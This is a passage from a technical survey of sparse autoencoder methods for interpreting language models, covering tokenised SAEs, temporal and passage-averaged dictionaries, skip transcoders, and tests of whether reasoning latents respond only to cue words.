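where $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the embedding of token $t$. In layers 0 to 10 of GPT-2, about 90 per cent of latents ended up with a cosine of at least 0.8 to some embedding, while no latent in an ordinary SAE did. Both dictionaries explained 96.5 per cent of the variance. The 90 per cent includes any latents that never fire, which the extra term can turn towards an embedding at no cost.

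Zhang and colleagues also tried fixing the decoder's directions to the token embeddings. In GPT-2, this did worse than always predicting the average activation. Later layers change a token's initial embedding too much for it to serve as the token's vector, which is a good reason to learn a separate table for each layer.

### Did the latents become more meaningful?

To gather evidence about meaning, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 latents from each of five GPT-2 dictionaries for complexity and consistency, without knowing which dictionary each latent came from. Complexity ranges from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), and consistency ranges from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (a pattern with no exceptions).

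| Dictionary | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| RES-JB (public, no table) | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Sparsity penalty | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Sparsity penalty, tokenised | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Top-k | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Top-k, tokenised | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The table raised the complexity of the top-k latents from 1.7 to 3.0. With only 20 latents per dictionary, the differences are uncertain. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2, the standard error of a difference between two dictionaries is about 0.4. Chance would then be unlikely to explain the gain of 1.3, but it could easily explain the gap of 0.5 between the tokenised top-k dictionary and RES-JB.

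RES-JB also complicates the comparison. It has no table, yet it scored 1.4 points higher on complexity than the other dictionary trained with a sparsity penalty, a larger difference than the table made to the top-k dictionary. Differences in size or training can evidently matter as much as the table, and the two ordinary dictionaries that the researchers trained themselves may have been unusually tied to particular tokens.

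The tokenised dictionary with a sparsity penalty is probably the one whose table of lone-token vectors was kept fixed during training. If so, its score of 2.9 suggests that fixed vectors are enough to move the latents away from single tokens, and that learning the vectors mainly improves reconstruction.

Automatic tests agree with the blind scores. For each latent, Dooms and Wilhelm took the passage that activated it most and found the shortest ending of that passage that still activated it. The tokenised dictionaries had fewer latents that needed only the last token and more that needed at least three tokens.

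Latents that need more than one token do not necessarily represent a topic. Of the first 25 latents the researchers listed from the tokenised top-k dictionary, only one followed an overall theme, the storylines of films. Many of the others responded to parts of words or to short sequences such as "shown that" and "found that", and four were barely active. In layers 5 to 10, between 10 and 50 per cent of the latents in tokenised dictionaries never fired usefully, up to twice as many as in ordinary ones, and the researchers had not found out why.

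### What subtraction does to the financial sense of "bank"

The difference between plain subtraction and a tokenised SAE can be seen in a small example, a text that contains only the words "loan", "river" and "bank", equally often. One feature of the activation represents the financial sense, and it is 1 on every "loan", 0 on every "river" and 1 on half the occurrences of "bank".

| Word | Share of text | Feature | After subtracting the token mean | Tokenised SAE: in the token vector | Tokenised SAE: in the latent |
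|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "loan" | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "river" | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "bank", financial | 1/6 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| "bank", riverside | 1/6 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The feature has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/4. Its token means are 1, 0 and 0.5, with a variance of 1/6, so token identity explains two-thirds of the feature's variance.

After subtraction, "loan" no longer has the finance feature at all. A latent trained on the remainders could pick out the financial uses of "bank" but would miss "loan", which is always about finance. Words with only one sense lose the most, because their tokens predict the sense perfectly.

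The feature also now takes both positive and negative values. Because an SAE latent cannot be negative, the dictionary now needs two latents, one for the financial "bank" and one pointing the opposite way for the riverside "bank". The decoder's constant cannot supply the −0.5, because it would apply to "loan" and "river" as well.

On "bank", the feature used to be zero half the time and is now never zero. Over the whole example, the share of positions where it is nonzero falls from a half to a third, because it is now zero on "loan". In ordinary text the share rises instead, since most words occur in many topics. If 1 per cent of the occurrences of "the" are in financial text, a feature for that topic becomes 0.99 on those and changes from zero to −0.01 on the other 99 per cent.

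Each negative value is small enough to ignore, but every topic adds one, and for a given token they sum to the same vector at every occurrence. To recover sparse topic latents, the dictionary would have to cancel that vector, so it would again have to learn something specific to the token.

A tokenised SAE avoids this because limiting the number of active latents favours storing the feature's most common value for each token in $\mathbf{u}_t$, not its mean. If training penalises the latents' size instead, the best value to store is the median. For the finance feature on "the", the most common value and the median are both zero, so the topic latent can stay sparse and non-negative.

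Joint training still gives a finance latent no reason to fire on "loan". Because "loan" is always financial, the table can store that meaning without using a latent, and a finance latent that also fired on "loan" would use up a place without reducing the error. This resembles feature absorption, except that a token vector, rather than a token latent, takes over part of the general feature. The encoder may not learn this exception, though, because its input is the full activation, in which "loan" and the financial "bank" probably look alike. A finance latent might therefore fire on both.

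Something similar happened in real dictionaries when the encoder could no longer read the token. A reader suggested that Dooms and Wilhelm subtract the token vector before the encoder and add it back after the decoder, so that the encoder would receive only what the dictionary had to reconstruct. They replied that they had once removed the lone-token directions from the encoder completely. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" when each follows suitable context. Without those directions, such latents tended not to fire, which made them harder to interpret.

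Whichever method researchers use, they have to put the token part back before running the model on a reconstruction, because the model uses that part. When Cho and colleagues removed latents tied to single tokens, the model's score for the token fell by an average of 0.52 for numbers and 0.22 for function words, but only 0.06 for content nouns.

### Tables for pairs and longer sequences

When the table holds single tokens, many of the remaining latents respond to token pairs, so the obvious next step is to give common pairs their own vectors. A table of all possible pairs in GPT-2 would need nearly 2 trillion numbers, but a table of the 92,000 most common pairs, which Dooms and Wilhelm used in another test, would need about 71 million, less than twice as many as the single-token table. They call adding pairs mostly an engineering problem, and Dooms's project page lists it as future work.

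*Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026) examines how much of a language model can be replaced by a hashed n-gram table inside it. Hashing keeps the table small by using a fixed formula to assign each sequence to one of a limited number of rows, so unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. That may be acceptable in a model that only has to predict text, but in an SAE, a shared vector would be harder to interpret than the latents it replaced.

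Frequency may also be a poor guide to which pairs deserve a vector. "Of the" is very common, but its activation may be close to that of "the" alone. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) chooses pairs for a different purpose, to test whether units can tell a full phrase from either of its words. It ranks frequent phrases by pointwise mutual information,

$$\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

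which is high when two words occur together far more often than chance. Its examples include "social security" and "public health". Vectors for these pairs would capture much that a single-token table misses, but they would also take the meaning of the phrase away from the latents. Every lengthening of the sequences in the table moves more of what people call meaning out of the dictionary.

Single tokens may be a natural stopping point. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) searched language models for the smallest set of weights that could reproduce bigram predictions, which guess the next token from the current one alone. About 10 million weights were enough, even in models with over a billion. A model therefore seems to contain a small mechanism whose only input is the current token, and a single-token table can represent all of that input.

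Dooms and Wilhelm also suggest replacing the tokens in the table with the latents of an SAE from an earlier layer. The new dictionary would then have to represent only what the layers in between changed.

### Skip paths in transcoders

Other networks also use a separate path to keep predictable material out of a code. *Embedding interpretable ℓ1-regression into neural networks for uncovering temporal structure* (2026) describes an autoencoder for films of living cells. A constant background made small bursts of activity hard to see in the code, and a skip path that carried the background straight to the decoder removed it from the code. Average reconstruction error fell by about 12 per cent, which is small compared with the variation in the results.

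The closest relative in language-model research is the skip transcoder. A transcoder imitates one of the model's MLP blocks by reading the block's input and building its output from a few active latents. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) proposes adding a direct linear path from input to output. In the notation of the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, the output is

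$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x}$$

MLP blocks are thought to behave partly linearly, and the extra matrix in a skip transcoder can handle that part without using any latents. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), adding this matrix improved reconstruction without lowering interpretability scores. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) included skip transcoders in its public tools for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

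Both designs have an unpenalised path that accounts for whatever it can predict, but the two paths capture different things. The skip matrix acts on the whole activation, so it captures any linear effect, whether from the token or the context. But it cannot reproduce a detector that stays at zero until one particular token appears, because that response is not linear. A skip transcoder could therefore still have many token latents.

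Adding a skip matrix to an SAE wouldn't work either. An SAE's output is supposed to equal its input, so the matrix would learn to copy the activation and leave nothing for the latents to reconstruct. A token table can't do this, because it receives only the token. Adding a token table to a transcoder is possible in principle, but Dooms and Wilhelm say they can't answer the concern that their method may not work on transcoders.

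Higher interpretability scores don't necessarily mean that transcoders have found new concepts, either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

### Averaging the tokens away

The tokenised SAE does not seem to have become a standard design. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do not include it among the six recent designs they list in *Beyond Token Scale*, though they also object that lexical details in ordinary SAEs compete with meaning for a limited number of active latents. To address this, they train on passages instead of tokens. They average the activations over 32 to 512 consecutive tokens and give the SAE only the average.

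If the token parts varied independently, averaging over 128 tokens would cut their variance to under 1 per cent of its original value, while a topic that lasted through the passage would keep its full strength. Words repeat within a passage, so the real reduction is smaller, and an SAE trained to reconstruct the average can still lower its error by representing frequent words. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained a version to predict the average of a neighbouring passage, which is more likely to share the subject than the wording.

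The researchers sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. They counted a latent as high-level if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a concept that no simple surface rule could explain. In the averaged-passage dictionary, 34.8 per cent of the sampled latents qualified, compared with 17.2 per cent in an ordinary SAE. After the researchers removed cue words such as "wait", the averaged-passage dictionary recognised 66 per cent of the cases in which a model backtracked in its reasoning. Neither of the token-level SAEs they tested reached 5 per cent.

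Averaging over a passage loses the token-level detail that a token table keeps. A latent trained on whole passages can indicate that a passage is about finance, but it was not trained to show which occurrence of "bank" has the financial sense.

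## Can meaning be separated by how long it lasts in a text?

Training on passage averages assumes that a text usually keeps to one subject for many sentences while its words change at every position. Researchers could use this assumption instead of the token table, by looking for whatever stays the same from one token to the next without first estimating what each token predicts.

Bhalla and colleagues treat each token as the result of two kinds of variable. High-level variables, such as the topic and the speaker's intent, stay almost constant through a text, while low-level ones, such as a word's grammatical gender, belong to a single token. The idea is older than SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues cite a 2004 model of language by Griffiths and others, in which meaning depends on long stretches of text and grammar depends mostly on neighbouring words.

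A latent that stays on through whole passages, like the hypothetical one for plant biology, cannot be a plain token detector. Suppose 1 per cent of all text is about a subject, 5 per cent of the tokens in text on that subject are technical terms found nowhere else, and every other token is about equally common everywhere. A latent that stays on throughout the text on that subject would have a token share of only about 5 per cent. Selecting persistent latents therefore excludes much of what a token table would absorb, but the latents that remain do not necessarily represent meaning.

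Ordinary SAEs make no use of word order, since their loss is a sum over positions and shuffling the activations would not change it. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that the latents at different positions are independent. Real activations are far from independent. A weighted sum of the 500 preceding activations could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance at a position. Some of that is inevitable, because 500 random directions would capture about 22 per cent of any vector in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B.

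The limit on active latents can also lead an ordinary SAE to switch a topic latent off in the middle of a passage. The latent takes up one of the limited places at every token where it is active, so training favours keeping it on only where it reduces the error more than another latent would. This could explain why latents for concepts often fire at scattered positions, as Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) observed in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*.

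### Steady latents in one part of the dictionary

The Temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues has about 16,000 latents, with 20 active per token on average. The first fifth of the dictionary is the high-level part. The loss includes two reconstruction terms. One trains the high-level latents to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves. The other trains the whole dictionary to reconstruct it, so the low-level latents supply whatever is missing.

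A third term, the contrastive loss, compares neighbouring tokens. Take a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, and let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level latents' values on the second token of pair $i$ and their values on the first token of pair $j$. The term is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\log\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{c_{ij}} - c_{ii}\Big)$$

plus a matching term with the two tokens' roles exchanged. Subtracting $c_{ii}$ rewards similarity to the preceding token, while the sum over $j$ penalises similarity to the tokens in other pairs, which mostly come from other texts. Without that sum, latents with the same values everywhere would satisfy the term perfectly.

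Suppose two subject latents have the value 1 throughout a passage, so neighbouring tokens have a similarity of 1. If a negation latent in the same part of the dictionary also fires with value 1 on the word "not", the similarity between "not" and each neighbouring token drops to 0.82. Moving the negation latent to the low-level part restores the similarity to 1. The term therefore sorts latents by how long they stay active, regardless of what they represent.

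Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and compared them with ordinary top-k SAEs and with Matryoshka SAEs, which have the same two-part dictionary but no contrastive term. They measured steadiness by each active latent's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation itself, so lower values mean steadier latents.

| Model and dictionary | Variance explained | Jump, all latents | Jump, high-level part | Jump, low-level part |
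|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Temporal | 94% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 95% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pythia-160M, ordinary | 95% | 0.13 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, Temporal | 75% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | 75% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary | 76% | 0.13 | – | – |

Reconstruction barely worsened, but the dictionary as a whole became no steadier. The contrastive term therefore seems mainly to have moved the unsteady latents into the low-level part.

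The researchers then trained probes on the latents from exam questions to predict the subject of the exam, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. They call these semantics, context and syntax. The Temporal SAE did clearly better than the other dictionaries on semantics and context, and about as well on syntax. However, probes could recover the part of speech equally well from either part of the dictionary. The high-level latents also have to rebuild the activation, which depends on grammar.

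In a steering test with about 30 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a language model graded the output for the intended concept and for coherence. The Temporal SAE gave a better trade-off between the two than a Matryoshka SAE trained for the comparison or a public one, although the public dictionary's labels were narrower and therefore harder to satisfy. The list of steered latents also shows that the sorting is imperfect. The paper numbers high-level latents first, which puts the latents for vaccines and metastasis in the low-level part and a latent for words related to "Colorado or colon", which share little except their spelling, in the high-level part.

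In one variation on Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one, fewer than 25 positions back, instead of the token just before it. Accuracy in identifying which question a token came from rose by 11 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 10 points for part of speech and by 2 for exam subject. Requiring latents to last longer thus made them better for identifying the particular text, but not its subject. That fits the contrastive term, which rewards anything that distinguishes one text from the others in the batch.

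They also tried penalising change from one token to the next without comparing texts. Accuracy fell by 7 points on the exam subject and by 10 on the question, so most of the benefit may come from telling texts apart.

### Averaging over turns and passages

Der and colleagues apply the assumption to whole turns of a conversation. They average the activations of Qwen2.5 7B over a turn and train an SAE on the average. In one version, they also train a second SAE on what the average leaves out:

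$$\mathbf{x}_t = \bar{\mathbf{x}} + (\mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}})$$

This is the counterpart of subtracting token means, which are averages of one token's activations across many texts. The mean $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is taken over the tokens of a single text, much like the context part in Song and Zhong's decomposition.

To compare dictionaries, Der and colleagues gave a judge model the descriptions of a turn's active latents. The judge chose the turn-averaged list as the more complete account of a turn's characteristics in 87.9 per cent of comparisons. In a separate test, it identified the matching text out of ten 73.9 per cent of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95.0 per cent with the strongest latents of an ordinary SAE. Averaging therefore improves a summary of the turn but loses details that distinguish it from other turns.

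Averaging over a turn loses token-level detail, as averaging over a passage does. When applied to single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE had a squared error 1.8 times the average squared length of the activations, which is worse than always outputting zero. The average also weights every position equally, although models often gather information about a name at its last token or about a sentence at its full stop.

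Some of this loss is avoidable. Der and colleagues trained a single dictionary that used half its latents to reconstruct the turn's average activation and all of them to reconstruct each token's activation. Its relative error on tokens was 0.167, compared with 0.162 for an ordinary SAE.

Wang and colleagues separate the effect of averaging from the effect of persistence by giving the SAE different targets. They take two neighbouring passages, A and B, from the same document and run the model on each separately, so that no information passes between them through attention. All three of their dictionaries receive the average activation of one passage:

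- Mean-Chunk rebuilds that same average.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring passage.
- Joint-Chunk does both, using all its latents for the first task and only half of them for the second.

Only the last two directly reward what persists from one passage to the next. A dense network that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison predicted about 68 per cent of the variance in the neighbouring passage's average activation, and Joint-Chunk predicted 67 per cent. Much of a passage's average activation therefore persists, but this includes the document's language and layout as well as its subject.

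Mean-Chunk, the averaged-passage dictionary, had about twice the ordinary SAE's share of high-level latents. A Temporal SAE trained on the same text did no better than the ordinary SAE, with 16.8 per cent of its sampled latents high-level. The sample covered the whole dictionary, so a gain in the fifth assigned to high-level features may have been offset by a loss in the rest.

Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document. Each query passage had 749 candidates, one of which came from the same document but shared few words with the query. This match was among the five closest candidates for 77.0 per cent of queries with Cross-Chunk and 64.1 per cent with the Temporal SAE, the best of the token-level dictionaries.

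### What the past predicts and what is new

Lubana and colleagues define the persistent part as whatever earlier activations can predict. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part, built from the same dictionary $\mathbf{D}$:

$$\mathbf{x}_t \approx \mathbf{D}\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{pred},t} + \mathbf{D}\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{novel},t}$$

An attention layer computes the predictable code as a weighted average over earlier positions. An ordinary SAE then encodes the remainder as the novel code. Only the novel code has to be sparse, so a subject that continues for a page no longer uses up active latents at every token.

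On Gemma 2 2B, the predictable part made up 74 to 81 per cent of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11 to 17 per cent of the variance, while the novel part explained 64 to 66 per cent. One likely reason is that the predictable part includes the average of all activations. That average persists through every text but carries no information about any of them, because it is the same at every token.

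The predictable code follows the slower changes in a text. In stories written to have clear events, its values were more alike for two tokens from the same event than for two from different events. Ordinary SAE codes instead grouped occurrences of the same token, such as "and".

A stricter test used words whose relations existed only in the prompt. The researchers assigned words such as "apple" and "car" to the points of a network and gave the model a random walk through it, so only the order of the words showed which were neighbours. The predictable code reproduced the network's layout, while ordinary SAE codes did so only partly. When the researchers replaced the predictable code for the last word with that of another point, the model's next-word predictions changed as expected for four of nine points, and no other code allowed this. The words' usual meanings were irrelevant, so the predictable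 code must have captured something from context.

But the split does not cleanly separate context from token. The attention layer uses the current activation to choose which earlier positions to draw on, so it can find an earlier occurrence of the same word and count the repetition as predictable. The two parts also compete during training, and in some runs on Llama the novel part ended up representing almost everything. As with the token table and the latents in a tokenised SAE, the data alone do not determine how much each part should represent.

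In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) aim to encode what is new in a text and leave out what persists. Their encoder takes a step of a mathematical solution together with everything before it, and compresses the step into a few active latents. The decoder also receives the earlier text, so the latents need to carry only what the step adds. In their example, a step copies a number from a previous step, and the latents only have to indicate which number to use.

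The decoder has to reproduce each step word for word, so what a step adds includes its wording. The largest gains over token-level SAEs were therefore in shallow properties. With a small Qwen model on school-level problems, the error in predicting a step's length fell from 26 to 2, and the perplexity of its first token (roughly the number of equally likely options left) fell from 62 to 4. Accuracy in judging whether the step was correct rose only from 74 to 79 per cent, and on harder problems the token-level SAE did better.

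Yang and colleagues take the results as a sign that models partly represent these properties while generating a step. But the encoder receives the finished step as input, so its latents could simply store the step's length and first word.

### Properties that last and properties that matter

Persistence and token identity are different criteria, and neither matches meaning. The table compares them on some typical properties of a text.

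| Property | Lasts through a passage | Current token predicts it | Concerns meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the passage | yes | a little | yes |
| Language of the text | yes | mostly | no |
| Position in the text | changes slowly | hardly | no |
| Presence of the word "not" | no | completely | yes |
| Sense of "bank" | no | partly | yes |
| Capital letter | no | completely | no |

The two criteria give different results for language. Few Spanish tokens are common in English text, so subtracting token means would remove most of the difference between the languages. A persistence criterion would keep it, and Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE did. When they gave it a passage from Newton's *Principia* in Latin, one of the most active latents represented non-English text. Other latents that stayed active through long stretches had labels such as "formal language" and "numbers and years".

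Length caused a similar problem in the audit of human preferences, where the rejected answers averaged 49 tokens and the chosen ones 38. Latents for transition words, legal language and the word "the" followed this difference more closely than latents for crime or violence did. Latents can also keep firing after their subject has ended, as some did in the spliced passages when the text moved on to something unrelated.

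The predictable code of Lubana and colleagues also contains shallow information. In conversations, it separated the user's words from the assistant's and arranged tokens smoothly by position. Their examples of novel latents are labeled "optimism", "manipulation", "university" and "slang". Someone monitoring a model for manipulation would therefore have to look in the novel part, which changes quickly. However, the labels come from the passages that activate each latent most, so these latents may only detect typical words.

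A persistence criterion has more trouble with brief meaning than with lasting form. A single "not" can reverse what a sentence says without changing its subject. A text about money might mention a grassy bank once, so that "bank" has its riverside sense only at that word. The contrastive loss discourages high-level latents from representing either kind of meaning, and an average over 128 tokens gives a one-token signal less than 1 per cent of the weight.

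Lubana and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing the codes for the subject, verb and object in sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb. They made the same comparison in clearer versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between predictable codes were nearly the same in both versions. They interpret this as a sign that the code tracks the ambiguity, but a code that changed slowly regardless of grammar would give the same result.

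Whether something persists also depends on the unit of text. A latent for "not" switches on and off from token to token, but its average over a passage is fairly steady in a document full of negations. Averaging can therefore turn a repeated word or phrase into a lasting property. In an example from Der and colleagues, the model wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. Their turn-averaged SAE had a latent labelled as incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary SAE had nothing similar. The other answers they show for this latent are also wrong, but they begin with the same words, "The highest number below", so the latent may respond to the puzzle rather than the mistake.

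### Subject labels in place of meaning

Most of the tests measure how well a dictionary represents what a text is about. Bhalla and colleagues measure semantics by whether probes can identify the subject of an exam, such as European history or medicine. A probe can do this without distinguishing a true statement about medicine from a false one. Der and colleagues use a broader summary with 24 fields, including tone, intent and certainty, but some fields cover the text's language, layout and use of numbers, so representing form can also raise a dictionary's score.

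Their results also depend on the judge. In a check with two judge models, the turn-averaged latents won from 49 to 83 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and on whether the researchers supplied the first words of the judge's answer. They also compared the descriptions numerically with the summary, without a judge. The turn-averaged latents still scored highest, but only narrowly, with 0.663 compared with 0.647 for an ordinary SAE whose latents they summed over the turn.

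In the passage-matching test by Wang and colleagues, the wrong candidates had the same length as the right one but could differ from it in language, genre or layout. A latent that detects computer code would rule out many of them without representing what the code does. Cross-Chunk's training task, predicting one passage from an adjacent one, was also almost the same as the test. When the researchers grouped scientific papers by similarity, 70.6 per cent of a paper's nearest neighbours came from its own field with Cross-Chunk, compared with 66.7 per cent with an ordinary SAE. Mean-Chunk scored 66.6 per cent, even though it had twice as many high-level latents as the ordinary SAE.

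The test of reasoning goes further, because a passage about any subject can contain backtracking. Wang and colleagues had a language model write new passages in which someone revises a plan without using the cue words for backtracking. Mean-Chunk did far better than the token-level SAEs on these passages. A second set contained the cue words without the reasoning, much as another study inserted such words into unrelated text.

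Each dictionary's score was the average of its detection rate on the first set and its correct rejection rate on the second. Across five kinds of reasoning, the ordinary SAE scored 46.6 per cent and the Temporal SAE 25.9 per cent. A latent that never fired would score 50 per cent. Joint-Chunk dictionaries with three different weightings scored between 59 and 64 per cent. The Temporal SAE had been the best at detecting reasoning in the original passages, so keeping its latents steady between neighbouring tokens evidently didn't stop them from depending on particular words.

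The comparison was deliberately difficult for the token-level SAEs. The rewriting instructions were to remove from the reasoning passages the words that had activated these SAEs' latents, and to add those words to the passages without reasoning. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people searching for reasoning need to find examples that lack the usual cues.

The scoring rule also matters, because one strongly activating token was enough for a token-level latent to count as detecting backtracking. Averaging the ordinary SAE's latent over 128 tokens before scoring reduced false detections on passages with only cue words by 24 percentage points, but it also lowered the detection rate on the original backtracking passages by 31 points. A fairer test would also remove the words that contribute most to Mean-Chunk's latents, which could be found by deleting one word at a time.

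## How can one test whether a latent carries more than its token?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked whether latents that researchers had linked to reasoning respond to reasoning or only to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" and "let's". Wang and colleagues, whose backtracking tests follow up that study, illustrate the difference with two sentences. "Please wait by the entrance" contains a cue word but no reasoning, while "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" revises a plan without using "wait".

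### Why a sparse code might keep only the cue

Ma and colleagues start from a simplified model of an activation during reasoning:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ represents the cue and is the same every time. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything that varies with the wording and the steps. It points in a random direction within a $(k-1)$-dimensional space orthogonal to $\mathbf{v}_1$, and its average squared length is 1. The dictionary has one latent for each of the $k$ directions, so it could represent the activation perfectly without a sparsity penalty.

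As in the earlier calculation for a new latent, a sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$ moves each latent's value $\lambda/2$ towards zero, and sets values smaller than that to zero. The cue therefore keeps $a-\lambda/2$, however large $k$ is. The varied part has a typical amount of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ along each direction, so most of it disappears when $k$ is large. The theorem limits the average squared length that survives:

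$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{z}_{2:k}\rVert^2 \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_{2:k}$ holds the values of all the latents except the cue's. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the cue's latent is 0.75. The code keeps about 42 per cent of the varied part's squared length when that part covers 4 directions, but about 0.2 per cent when it covers 100. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for codes that keep a fixed number of the largest values.

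In this model, the code keeps the cue because the cue is the only thing that all reasoning has in common. If a language model had a direction for backtracking that was present whatever the wording, that direction would be as stable as the cue, and by the same argument the code would keep it. The theorem therefore assumes that reasoning has no direction of its own, which is the point in dispute. Ma and colleagues describe the theory as a motivation for their experiments.

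### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

To find candidates, they ran 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 general texts through a model, cutting each to 64 tokens. The reasoning texts were either solutions to hard mathematics problems or step-by-step answers to general questions. For each latent, they took the highest value in each text and calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. The 100 latents with the largest $d$ became the candidates.

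A latent that tracks reasoning in general should appear on the lists for both kinds of reasoning text. In the Gemma 3 models, the two lists of 100 had only 11 to 32 latents in common.

Ma and colleagues then found the tokens and short sequences that activated each candidate most, and inserted a few of them into 500 general texts. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or replacing existing words. They again used Cohen's $d$, this time to compare the texts with and without the insertions, and kept the largest of the eight results. The table shows the percentage of candidates in each class. The main experiments covered 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and the Gemma 2 experiments covered four.

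| Class | Change after insertion | Main experiments | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of at least 0.8 | 23–66% | 1–8% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% | 4–18% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% | 29–36% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% | 44–57% |

Adding up the first three classes gives the paper's main result, that 45 to 90 per cent of candidates responded to inserted tokens. The paper gives this range for all 22 combinations it tested, but the range holds only for the 14 main ones. With the Gemma 2 models, Llama 3.1 8B and two other ways of choosing candidates, the range is 43 to 96 per cent.

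To count as responding, even in the lowest class, a latent needs to shift by only a fifth of a standard deviation, which it could do while depending mostly on context. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, insertion raised the candidates' mean value from 417 to 550, close to their mean of 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, while on reasoning text it was 144, so the insertions reproduced the strongest responses better than the typical ones.

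Some of the effect may also come from disrupting the text. In that layer, putting the tokens at the start, where the model has almost no context, worked best for 70 per cent of latents. Inserting random tokens in the same places would show how much of the change depends on the cue words.

### Searching for counterexamples

Latents that did not respond to insertion could still depend on longer phrases or on style. Ma and colleagues gave up to 20 of these latents per combination to a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, along with the tokens and passages that activated them most. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what each latent detects and wrote two kinds of test. The first was text without reasoning that should activate the latent, and it succeeded if the latent reached half its highest value on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage, and it succeeded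 if the latent stayed below a twentieth of that value. The search stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds.

None of the 248 latents tested in the main experiments met the criteria for a reasoning feature, nor did any in the additional experiments. One of them detects the phrase "First, I need to". It fires on "First, I need to wipe the table" but not on a solution that begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles". The insertion test had classified this latent as context-dependent, probably because the inserted sequences were at most three tokens long.

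Under these strict criteria, a single latent has to fire reliably on reasoning, ignore other text that contains the usual phrases, and remain stable under any paraphrase that preserves the reasoning. The search for exceptions also adapts to each latent, and a handful of exceptions is enough for the latent to fail. Many useful latents for other concepts would probably fail too, so running the same search on a latent that people already trust would help.

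Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. In one reasoning passage, the writer considers where to look for recent progress in AI. The apparent paraphrase states only that generative AI is advancing rapidly, leaving out the deliberation the latent was supposed to detect. Ma and colleagues accept that a latent could respond to both cue words and reasoning, and that many latents together could represent reasoning even if no single one does.

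### Control tasks

Testing many latents together usually means training a probe on them, and the probe may succeed by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo's activations. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

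| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely improved its prediction of parts of speech but made it much better at memorising words. The probe predicted parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer, but this may be only because words are easier to identify there, so accuracy alone is not a clear basis for comparing the layers.

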